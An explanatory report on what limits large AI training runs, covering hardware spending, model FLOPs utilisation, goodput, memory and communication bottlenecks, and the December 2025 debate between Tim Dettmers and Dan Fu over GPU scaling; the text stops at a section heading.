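# Does compute spending or hardware utilisation limit progress in training large AI models?

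## What limits a training run: spending, chips and utilisation

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running text through it, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting every parameter to improve the prediction. No single computer could do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers spread it across thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. More arithmetic generally produces a better model, and developers can do more by buying more chips or by getting more useful work out of the chips they already have.

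In practice, the choice is whether to spend the next dollar on more hardware or on engineers who can get more out of existing hardware. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, put capital expenditure (money for chips, buildings, networks and power equipment) at $64.6 billion for Microsoft in its 2025 financial year, and at $91.4 billion for Alphabet and $69.7 billion for Meta in 2025. At that scale, they write, each percentage point of utilisation recovered across a large fleet is worth millions of dollars.

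### Inside a training run

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model takes a batch of tokens and predicts the next ones. In the backward pass, the software works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and whether to raise or lower it. The software then updates the parameters and starts the next batch.

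Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which makes the amount easy to estimate. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) sets out the three multiplications in a standard layer: one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each of them uses every parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and gives the usual rule of thumb:

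training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Attention accounted for about 2% of the total computation in Beam's main training stage.

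The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which contain thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. A common one, NVIDIA's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the parameters alone of a 530-billion-parameter model takes more than a terabyte at two bytes each, so developers have to split the model across many chips. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues spread one copy of a model that size over 280 GPUs (*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, 2022). A cluster is a group of such chips with a network fast enough for them to exchange results at every step.

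### Number formats and peak throughput

A number format is the way a chip stores a number in bits. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, makes this workable by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, so that blocks of tiny values and blocks of huge values can both use the whole range.

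Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four or six times as fast in FP4, depending on the chip. A figure for peak throughput, a chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second (FLOP/s), therefore means little without the number format.

Shorter number formats are less precise, which can make the trained model slightly worse. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The two scored 62.58% and 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the FP4 model's loss (its prediction error) ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. This got the loss gap against full BF16 training below 1.2% on an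 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% on a mixture-of-experts model, each after a trillion tokens. When they put every layer of the smaller model into FP4, training broke down somewhere past 300 billion tokens. So a developer cannot count on the full four- or sixfold gain. Testing a recipe also uses compute, because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

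NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100's peak speed in BF16 as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 operations). That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that software has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, at 989 teraFLOP/s, and is called the dense peak. A developer who calculates utilisation from the sparse figure will therefore report half the true value. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, advises its customers to use the dense peak, as published results do.

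### The arithmetic of a run

Four quantities determine how much training a run gets done:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × time × MFU

MFU stands for model FLOPs utilisation. It is the share of the chips' peak that goes into operations the model actually requires.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running in BF16 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) it would perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations at full speed. At an MFU of 40%, the run delivers about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% it delivers about 1.5 × 10^25, and the developer would need another 10,000 chips or another 90 days to make up the difference. NVIDIA's 2025 report put the training of a leading model at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP), a range that includes the 40% run at about 31 yottaFLOP.

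The example assumes 90 days without a fault. In real runs, chips fail, the job stops, and engineers or software restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Goodput is the share of a run's time spent on training progress that isn't lost in these restarts. If MFU is measured only while the job is running, goodput must be included as another factor in the identity.

Beam's training run provides a check with real numbers. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and counted each GPU's peak throughput as 2,250 teraFLOP/s. At full speed, the run would have used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company reports an average MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%, which together leave 14% of the peak, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gave 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within about a tenth, which is reasonably close given that the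 percentages are rounded.

### MFU and the figures that resemble it

Google introduced MFU in 2022, in the paper on its PaLM language model. As NVIDIA (2026) explains in *Measure GPU Compute Efficiency at Scale with NVIDIA Tensor Flop Utilization*, the idea is to compare the tokens per second that a run achieves with the most the same chips could process at peak speed. Written out with the rule of thumb:

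MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Several other figures also go by "utilisation" or "efficiency", and most of them can look healthy while training is slow.

| Measure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | Operations the model requires, per second | Peak throughput of the chips in use |
| Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) | All operations the chips execute, repeats included, per second | Peak throughput of the chips in use |
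| Goodput | Time spent on training progress that is kept | Total time of the run |
| Occupancy | Chip time assigned to some job | Available chip time |
| "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools | Time with at least one program running on the chip | Total time |

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which often do not all fit in memory, so software discards some and recalculates them later. Only HFU counts this repeated work, which occupies the chips without speeding up training. Korthikanti and colleagues found that recalculating everything added 30–40% to running time. They removed most of that work for their 530-billion-parameter model, on 2,240 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2% and training ran 29% faster, but HFU hardly changed, going from roughly 56% to 55%.

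Occupancy is an even less reliable measure of useful work. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 post by the research institute Ai2, reports that the institute's researchers could not get GPUs quickly enough for debugging, so some of them kept idle jobs on GPUs and connected to them when needed. Those GPUs were fully occupied but contributed nothing. Occupancy can also overstate useful work when the jobs are real. Reflection's 6,144 chips had a job for almost all of the 21.9 days, but their MFU was 21% even in steady running.

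The "GPU utilisation" figure on a monitoring screen is little better as a guide. According to CoreWeave's documentation, NVIDIA's standard figure records whether any program, however small, is running on the chip. It can therefore be high while the chip's matrix units mostly wait for data. A low MFU does not show whether the time went to communication, other kinds of calculation or idling. NVIDIA's engineers now also estimate utilisation from counters on the chip, a measure they call tensor FLOP utilisation (TFU).

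In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google (2025) try to measure the overall efficiency of the company's fleet of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, by multiplying three shares. Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. It can be lower than occupancy, because a job that needs 1,024 chips but has only 1,000 occupies those 1,000 without making progress. Runtime goodput is the share of that time which produces saved progress, so work done between the last checkpoint and a crash does not count. Program goodput compares the ideal running time with the actual one, much as MFU does.

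Sources define "goodput" differently. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses it for the total productive work a whole cluster completes per unit of time, which is an amount rather than a share. The study's main measure for a single job, the effective training time ratio, is closer to Reflection's goodput, but it also counts time spent waiting in the queue against the job.

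### Effective compute

So far every useful operation has counted the same. But some methods get more out of each operation than others. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given performance, and it gives a broader total:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed baseline

Suppose a new method reaches the old performance with half the operations. Its relative efficiency is 2, and the 20% run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is now equivalent to the 40% run with the old method. Forecasters often reason in terms of this effective compute. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted five orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Effective compute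 is a less exact measure than training compute because it depends on the baseline and the test of performance, and researchers have to infer it from scaling laws, the curves that relate performance to compute.

The factors also affect one another, so MFU is a poor target in itself. Adding chips usually lowers utilisation somewhat. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 GPUs to 2,240, with eight times as much text per step, MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%, so throughput increased by a factor of about 7.7 rather than 8.

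Moving to a shorter number format can lower MFU while speeding up training. In a standard industry speed test, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using NVFP4 trained a 405-billion-parameter model to a set quality in 64.6 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 older Blackwell chips using FP8. The newer chip's peak speed in FP4 is three times its peak in FP8. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but training speed clearly rose less than threefold.

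Mixture-of-experts models raise the same difficulty. CoreWeave warns that sending tokens between experts takes time, so models with many small experts reach a much lower MFU than dense models of comparable size, which use every parameter for every token. Developers still build mixture-of-experts models to reduce the number of operations. A design that halved MFU but needed only a third of the training compute would finish in two-thirds of the time.

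### What it means for something to be the limit

Since the factors multiply, a 10% rise in any of them adds 10% to the total, so the formula alone doesn't show whether chips or utilisation is the constraint. The factors differ in how much money and time a 10% rise takes. In this sense, the limit is the factor whose improvement would add the most progress per dollar, or per month if the developer is short of time.

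Suppose, for illustration, that an installed H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the building and the network. For a developer with 10,000 of them at 20% MFU, one more percentage point is a 5% gain, equal to 500 chips or $20 million. If engineers can deliver it for $5 million, utilisation is the limit. At 40% MFU the same point is worth only 250 chips, or $10 million, and is probably harder to gain because the easy fixes have been made. Utilisation gains are also capped. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters, where 35–50% counts as healthy. Reaching that range would multiply output by 1.75 to 2.5, but a developer can do this only once, whereas it can keep buying chips for as long as money and supply last.

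The limiting factor depends a good deal on the developer's situation. If chips are available to buy but money is short, hardware and engineering compete for the same budget, and the comparison above is enough to identify the limit.

When a developer has the money but can't get enough chips, or the electricity to run them, hardware access is the limit. It is then worth paying for engineering that gets more out of the existing chips, and for research into methods that need less compute, even at a price per unit of training that would be too high if more chips were available. Small teams face a similar problem, whatever the reason for their shortage. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Ai2, described in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) how a handful of people built a coding model with 32 GPUs. Running tests on every artificial training example would have cost too much, so they used a crude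 check of whether two attempted fixes partly overlapped, and the resulting data worked.

Some developers have plenty of chips but use them inefficiently. Partway through the Beam run, Reflection restarted the job with accumulated fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps. This gave about 26% more lasting progress per day from the same machines, a gain that would have taken 1,600 extra GPUs at the old rate.

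These situations can overlap. At Ai2, researchers' outstanding requests come to two or three times the GPUs available. A researcher in the queue cannot get chips, while the institute is presumably limited by its budget. The shortage also caused some of the waste, since people parked idle jobs because they feared not getting a GPU in time. More chips would have eased that, but Ai2 changed its scheduler instead and now gives projects a budget of GPU time.

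In December 2025, a public argument began over which of these descriptions fits the largest developers. Dettmers wrote in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully and that scaling had perhaps one or two years left. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that leading training runs often reached an MFU of only about 20%, so developers could get much more out of existing chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case.

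## Why chips run below their peak speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only while all of its matrix units are multiplying. During training, these units spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, for other kinds of arithmetic to finish, for results from other chips, or for the slowest part of the cluster. Better software removes some of these delays, but others come from the chips or from the way models learn.

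### Waiting for memory

A GPU keeps the model's parameters in memory chips next to the processor and has to load them before it can calculate. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from this memory. Dividing its BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s by this figure gives about 295 operations per byte. A calculation that does less with each byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Engineers call this way of estimating speed the roofline model:

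attainable speed = peak throughput, or operations per byte × memory bandwidth, whichever is lower

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, which moves at least 6n² bytes at two bytes per number. It therefore does at most n/3 operations per byte moved, and n must be about 890 or more for an H100 to run at full speed. At n = 256, the chip does at most 85 operations per byte, which limits it to 29% of its peak however good the code is. Switching to the shorter FP8 format does not lower the threshold, because the chip moves half as many bytes but also calculates twice as fast. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives almost the same threshold for 8-bit numbers, 896.

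The matrices in a large model are thousands of numbers wide, so they pass this test easily, but the pieces can fail it when software splits the matrices across many chips. New hardware has not made the test much easier or harder. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, said in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the ratio was around 300 for most GPUs and had stayed reasonably stable over three generations of NVIDIA chips.

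### Work other than matrix multiplication

Between matrix products, a model rescales rows of numbers, adds arrays and applies simple functions to every element. These steps need little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues timed the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs (*Data Movement Is All You Need*, 2020). Matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, while rescaling steps made up 0.17% of the operations and 25.5% of the time. On these figures, doubling the speed of the matrix units would have made the layer only 1.44 times as fast.

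The usual remedy is fusion, in which software merges several small operations into one program so that the numbers stay on the chip between operations. Ivanov and colleagues used fusion and a better arrangement of the data in memory to run the layer 1.3 times as fast as general-purpose software did. Fusion has since become routine, so the 61% figure is of historical interest. The underlying problem remains, because chip makers have sped up matrix multiplication more than everything else.

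Attention can keep a chip below its peak speed because it needs exponentials as well as matrix products. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reach 2,250 teraFLOP/s in BF16, about twice as much as the previous generation, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the units that calculate exponentials improved more slowly. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that one block of attention now needs 2,048 clock cycles for its matrix products and another 2,048 for its exponentials. If the chip did one after the other, its matrix units would be idle half the time. Good software does both at once, and in one program profiled in the paper, removing every remaining idle cycle would have added only 3.7% to throughput.

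NVIDIA has also responded by doubling the speed of exponentials in attention on Blackwell Ultra, and says its next generation, Rubin, will compute them two to four times as fast as Blackwell, depending on the number format. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) cites these changes as a reason the slowest part of the calculation can differ between chip generations.

### What the chips have to send one another

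Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, estimates that a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 12.9 terabytes during training. The parameters take up only 0.8 terabytes. The rest goes to intermediate results, gradients (the corrections from the backward pass) and the running records used to update each parameter. Holding all of it would take at least 161 H100s.

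Developers combine four ways of dividing the work. The last column of the table, which follows Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, gives the total traffic for one training step. N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers and d the length of the list of numbers that represents a token.

| Form | What each chip or group holds | What the chips exchange | Numbers sent per step |
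|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, k copies | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 2N(k − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism, t slices | A slice of every matrix | Partial results, in every layer | 4bLd(t − 1) |
| Pipeline parallelism, p stages | A few consecutive layers | Finished results, between stages | 2bd(p − 1) |
| Expert parallelism, e groups | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to an expert | 2bd(L − 1)(e − 1)/e |

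In data parallelism, every copy of the model must make the same update, so the copies have to add up their gradients first. This traffic depends on the size of the model, not the batch, so a larger batch means less traffic per unit of computation. Tensor parallelism is more demanding because each chip has only part of every sum, and the next layer can't start until the chips have combined the parts. In a model with 100 layers, splitting every matrix eight ways produces about 93 times as much traffic as dividing the layers among 16 pipeline stages.

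A standard H100 server links eight GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, while the network between servers has a fifth to a tenth of the bandwidth. Developers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism among chips with the fastest connections. Traffic between chips doesn't always slow training, because a chip can often calculate and communicate at once. It lowers MFU when the chip runs out of other work before the data arrives.

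The pipeline sends little but has a different problem, which is that its stages depend on one another. Software cuts the batch into m microbatches and passes them through p stages. The last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch has gone through the p − 1 stages before it, and the backward pass has the same delay in reverse:

idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 pipeline stages and 64 microbatches, the chips are idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19%. With only 16 microbatches, it would be 48%. Interleaving reduces idle time by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers instead of one. Using four blocks per stage has the same effect as quadrupling the number of microbatches, so it cuts the 19% to 5.5%, but it increases network traffic. A newer schedule fills the gaps with the part of the backward pass whose results no other stage needs. In principle, this eliminates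 the idle time if the chips have enough memory and there are at least 31 microbatches in this example.

Splitting a batch of fixed size into more microbatches makes each one smaller, so the roofline limit applies again. To use more microbatches without shrinking them, the developer needs a larger batch.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to run

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Storing all the parameters takes many GPUs, but each token needs too little computation to keep those GPUs busy while data moves between them. Without optimisation, this data transfer can take up to 60% of training time, according to NVIDIA.

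Each of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer is also small and receives only about 128 tokens at a time, so one dimension of its matrix multiplication is only 128. However large the other two dimensions are, the multiplication performs fewer than 128 operations per byte moved in BF16, which limits an H100 to 43% of its peak under the roofline model. Sorting the tokens and sending them to the right expert adds about 9% to a layer's running time, even after optimisation. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips wait for the chip running that expert.

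These small tasks can also leave the GPU waiting for the CPU, which takes several microseconds to start each one, sometimes longer than the GPU needs to finish the previous one. Matrix products took about 70% of the running time in a dense model, Llama 3 405B, but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Faster matrix units therefore raise throughput by less than they raise peak speed. When NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of its GB200 chips, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled the peak speed but raised throughput by only 22%.

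Software can recover much of the loss. On H100s, sending tokens between experts still took 30–40% of each step after NVIDIA improved the communication software. Its engineers then paired the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so the chips could calculate for one while sending data for the other. Communication that did not overlap with calculation fell below 5%. But the engineers had to reserve part of each GPU for communication, which made the matrix products roughly 20% less efficient.

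With all of these improvements, NVIDIA reached 368 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 H100s, which is about 18% of the FP8 peak or 37% of the BF16 peak. The test also forced tokens to spread evenly among the experts, which real training does not do. A low MFU on this kind of model therefore does not prove that the developer's engineers were careless.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves chips idle

After the main stage of training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Writing the answers is the slow part because the model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to reload the active parameters while doing only two operations with each.

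Generating many answers at once helps, because each load of the model's weights from memory then serves all of them. Pope's rule of thumb, in the lecture for Patel, is that the number of answers in progress should exceed about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. By this rule, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters needs more than about 2,400 answers in progress.

Reinforcement learning rarely stays near that number, because some answers are much longer than others. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight A40s, an older type of GPU, with 128 answers per batch. Each GPU achieved 13.71 teraFLOP/s at first, but only 0.11 near the end, when a few long answers were left. Depending on the maximum answer length, the chips spent between 46%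 and 82% of the generation time on a single unfinished answer.

Using more chips speeds up that last answer, but far less than in proportion. When Zhao and colleagues spread it over eight GPUs instead of two, the time per token fell only from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds. *DORA* (2026) also concludes that extra computing power can't remove the long tail, because memory limits the speed.

Writing takes up most of the time in several such systems. The share was 64–82% for Zhao and colleagues, 50–76% in *TAILROLL* (2026) and 60–80% in *BatchGen* (2026). *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four tests on newer GPUs, idle chips wasted 13–30% of the available time and shrinking batches another 3–10%. The systems reached 57–83% of the best possible throughput. That limit assumes that the training phase already runs perfectly, so the systems fall further short of the chips'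 peak speed.

Much of this idling is avoidable. The backward pass can start on finished answers while the rest are still being generated, as long as the parameters don't change until all the answers are finished. Jacob and colleagues moved the remaining answers onto fewer GPUs and used the freed GPUs for training, which made the whole process up to 1.36 times as fast.

Another approach is to let the GPUs keep generating answers with a slightly outdated version of the model. This raises utilisation, but the model then learns from answers that its current version did not generate, which can make training unstable. *TAILROLL* points out that GPUs are also still idle for part of each period in which the system collects answers.

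The experiments by Zhao and by Jacob used at most eight GPUs, and both teams were proposing a remedy. The experiments establish the cause well, but the amount of speed lost at a leading developer could be quite different.

### Why added chips become less productive

Suppose a developer has dealt with all of this and wants to finish sooner by doubling the number of chips. The easiest way is to double the batch and let the new chips process the extra text. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, the extra accuracy is hardly useful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

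progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so each step uses twice as many operations to make a third more progress. This waste lowers algorithmic efficiency but not MFU, because the chips are still doing operations that the model requires.

The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds this in its scaling laws. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues saw the critical size grow similarly during training for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them later, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

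*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a formula for batch size from earlier experiments, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. The batch size is 10 million tokens for a run of one trillion tokens and about 30 million for a run of ten trillion. The longer run can use batches three times as large, but it needs 3.4 times as many steps, which have to run one after another.

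A developer can instead divide each step more finely, but then latency, the delay before a message or calculation starts, becomes important. A message between servers takes at least about a microsecond, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured no matrix product on an A100 shorter than 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices were. These delays were negligible in the training runs of 2024, where a typical matrix product lasted one to ten milliseconds. They would matter if developers cut the work into pieces a thousand times smaller.

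Jobs that use more chips also fail more often, which lowers goodput. If each chip causes an interruption every 50,000 hours on average, a job on 1,000 chips stops about every two days, and a job on 100,000 chips stops about every half-hour.

### How large a run could become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined most of these limits in a simulation to find how much training is possible in three months. For each size of run, the simulation searches the ways of dividing the work and picks the fastest. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter, models that get deeper as they grow, and batches that grow only with the sixth root of training compute. They also generously assume that chips never fail, nothing needs recalculating, and each token goes to just one expert, with tokens spread evenly across the experts.

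On H100s in servers of eight, utilisation stays close to the single-GPU level in training runs of up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. In larger runs, it falls below 80% of that level. Even at peak speed, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need at least 2.5 million H100s for three months.

Latency limits a three-month training run to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP at any utilisation. A model with 100 layers needs 400 consecutive matrix multiplications per step. At nine microseconds each, including network delay, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough text to train a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

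The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption about batch size. In the simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. If the critical batch size grew with roughly the cube root of training compute, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the threshold for dense models would rise from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The formula based on training tokens gives a result between these two. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, it allows batches about five times as large as the baseline does, which would raise the threshold roughly 25-fold. However, this applies the formula to more than a thousand times as much text as in the runs that *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used it for.

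Even the baseline threshold was about a hundred times the size of the largest run of 2024. The simulation therefore suggests that run size does not explain an MFU of 20% today. More likely causes are factors the simulation simplifies or leaves out, such as traffic between many small experts, launch delays and failures.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that joining any number of H100s through NVLink would raise the threshold for dense models to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and that also cutting latency to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10^31. NVIDIA's current systems are a step in that direction, joining 72 GPUs in one NVLink group instead of the earlier eight. NVIDIA measured the time taken to send tokens to their experts. On H100s, going from 8 to 64 GPUs increased the time sevenfold, from 661 to 4,626 microseconds. On GB200 chips, where all 64 fit in one group, it rose from 391 to 675 microseconds.

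Larger groups have removed a major delay for DeepSeek-V3, and on GB200 the slowest part is now the processor that issues the instructions. Their effect on the largest runs is less clear, because a run at the threshold would still need tens of thousands of these groups, with slower links between them.

### Which losses developers can recover

Software can recover the time that chips lose through poor scheduling, including unnecessary memory reads and writes, delays in starting tasks, most pipeline idling, and communication that could overlap with calculation. It can also recover much of the idle time in reinforcement learning, since Jacob and colleagues reached 77–97% of the best possible throughput without changing what the model learns from. These gains take expert work, which engineers may have to repeat for new hardware. For example, NVIDIA needed quite different improvements for the same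 model on H100 and GB200.

Other losses can only be reduced with different hardware. Better scheduling cannot make an H100 load data from memory faster than 3.35 terabytes per second, or make the network between servers as fast as NVLink. More memory per chip can also help indirectly. A GB200 has 192 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 80 on the H100, which allowed NVIDIA to train DeepSeek-V3 with four pipeline stages instead of eight. In these cases the developer has to buy new equipment to raise utilisation, so spending and utilisation are not really alternatives.

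The remaining losses come from the algorithm itself. Layers have to run in order, each update depends on the one before, a model generates its answers token by token, and larger batches stop helping beyond a certain size. Developers can change the algorithm, for example by making models wider and shallower or by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, but they may then get a worse model for the same number of operations.

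## The dispute over hardware limits and unused capacity

The two researchers who argued over these limits in December 2025 both specialise in making AI models cheaper to run. Dettmers works at Ai2 and is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is known for QLoRA, a method for adapting large models with little memory by storing their parameters in four bits each. Fu is Together AI's vice-president of kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU, and an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego. Fu helped write FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step.

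In his essay, published on 10 December, Dettmers argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do whatever people can do, will not arrive because computing is close to its physical limits. Fu replied within a week in "Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective", and the two then debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They partly disagree about what AGI means, though their claims about computing don't depend on the definition. Dettmers requires AGI to do physical work, while Fu points to the useful work that models already do.

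Together AI sells computing power and the software that speeds it up, so it has a commercial interest in Fu's view. Dettmers is sceptical of both routes to more training. He moved from efficiency research to coding agents in August 2024, partly because he thought efficiency research had reached diminishing returns.

### Physical limits on chips

Dettmers argues that moving data limits what hardware can do. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic very efficient, he writes, but the numbers still have to travel to the arithmetic units. For example, large and small caches, the small memories on a processor, use the same technology, but large ones are slower because the data has further to go. In his view, engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but its memory could not keep up. He also considers the transformer, the design behind most large language models,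 "close to physically optimal", so he expects little from new model designs either.

Hardware records support the part of the argument about memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest chips of each year, peak throughput in 16-bit formats grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by only 29.6%. Much of the gap opened in 2017, when NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, its units for matrix multiplication. If Reiner Pope is right that the ratio of operations to bytes has stayed near 300 for three generations, the gap has not clearly widened since.

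Dettmers does not estimate how far current chips are from their physical limits, which could still be a long way off. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expected the price of computation to stop falling after about a millionfold improvement. Her forecast could easily be wrong, since it also covers specialised chips and economic efficiency. But Cotra accepts that computation is physical and still leaves room for that much improvement, so the premise alone cannot support a deadline of a year or two.

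### Performance per dollar since 2018

Dettmers writes that "GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018." He attributes later gains to features that chip makers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers on the chip, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak 16-bit throughput per dollar rose by 40.8% a year across all the chips in their data, doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. These are single trends for the whole period, so there could have been a slowdown after 2018 that they don't show.

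Individual chips provide a rough check on the later years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of training compute, gives BF16 peaks of 0.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the A100, 10^15 for the H100 and 2.5 × 10^15 for Blackwell. NVIDIA released these chips in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so throughput in the same number format rose about eightfold in four years. Launch prices of the fastest chips rose by 22.7% a year over the long run, which is a factor of about 2.3 over four years. If prices followed that trend, peak throughput per dollar rose by a factor of about 3.7. Actual prices may have risen faster, but they would have had to rise eightfold to cancel the gain.

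The last step, from the H100 to Blackwell, came largely from putting two dies, or pieces of silicon, in each chip instead of one. Each Blackwell die reaches about 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, only a quarter more than the H100 did two years earlier. Dettmers would call joining two dies a one-off improvement.

His date does not fit his own list very well. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, so half the features came before the supposed peak. The argument works better as a warning that such features will run out. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that ever shorter number formats can keep making chips faster. After FP4, one more halving would leave two bits, which can represent only four values.

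### Whether better chips used to cancel the costs

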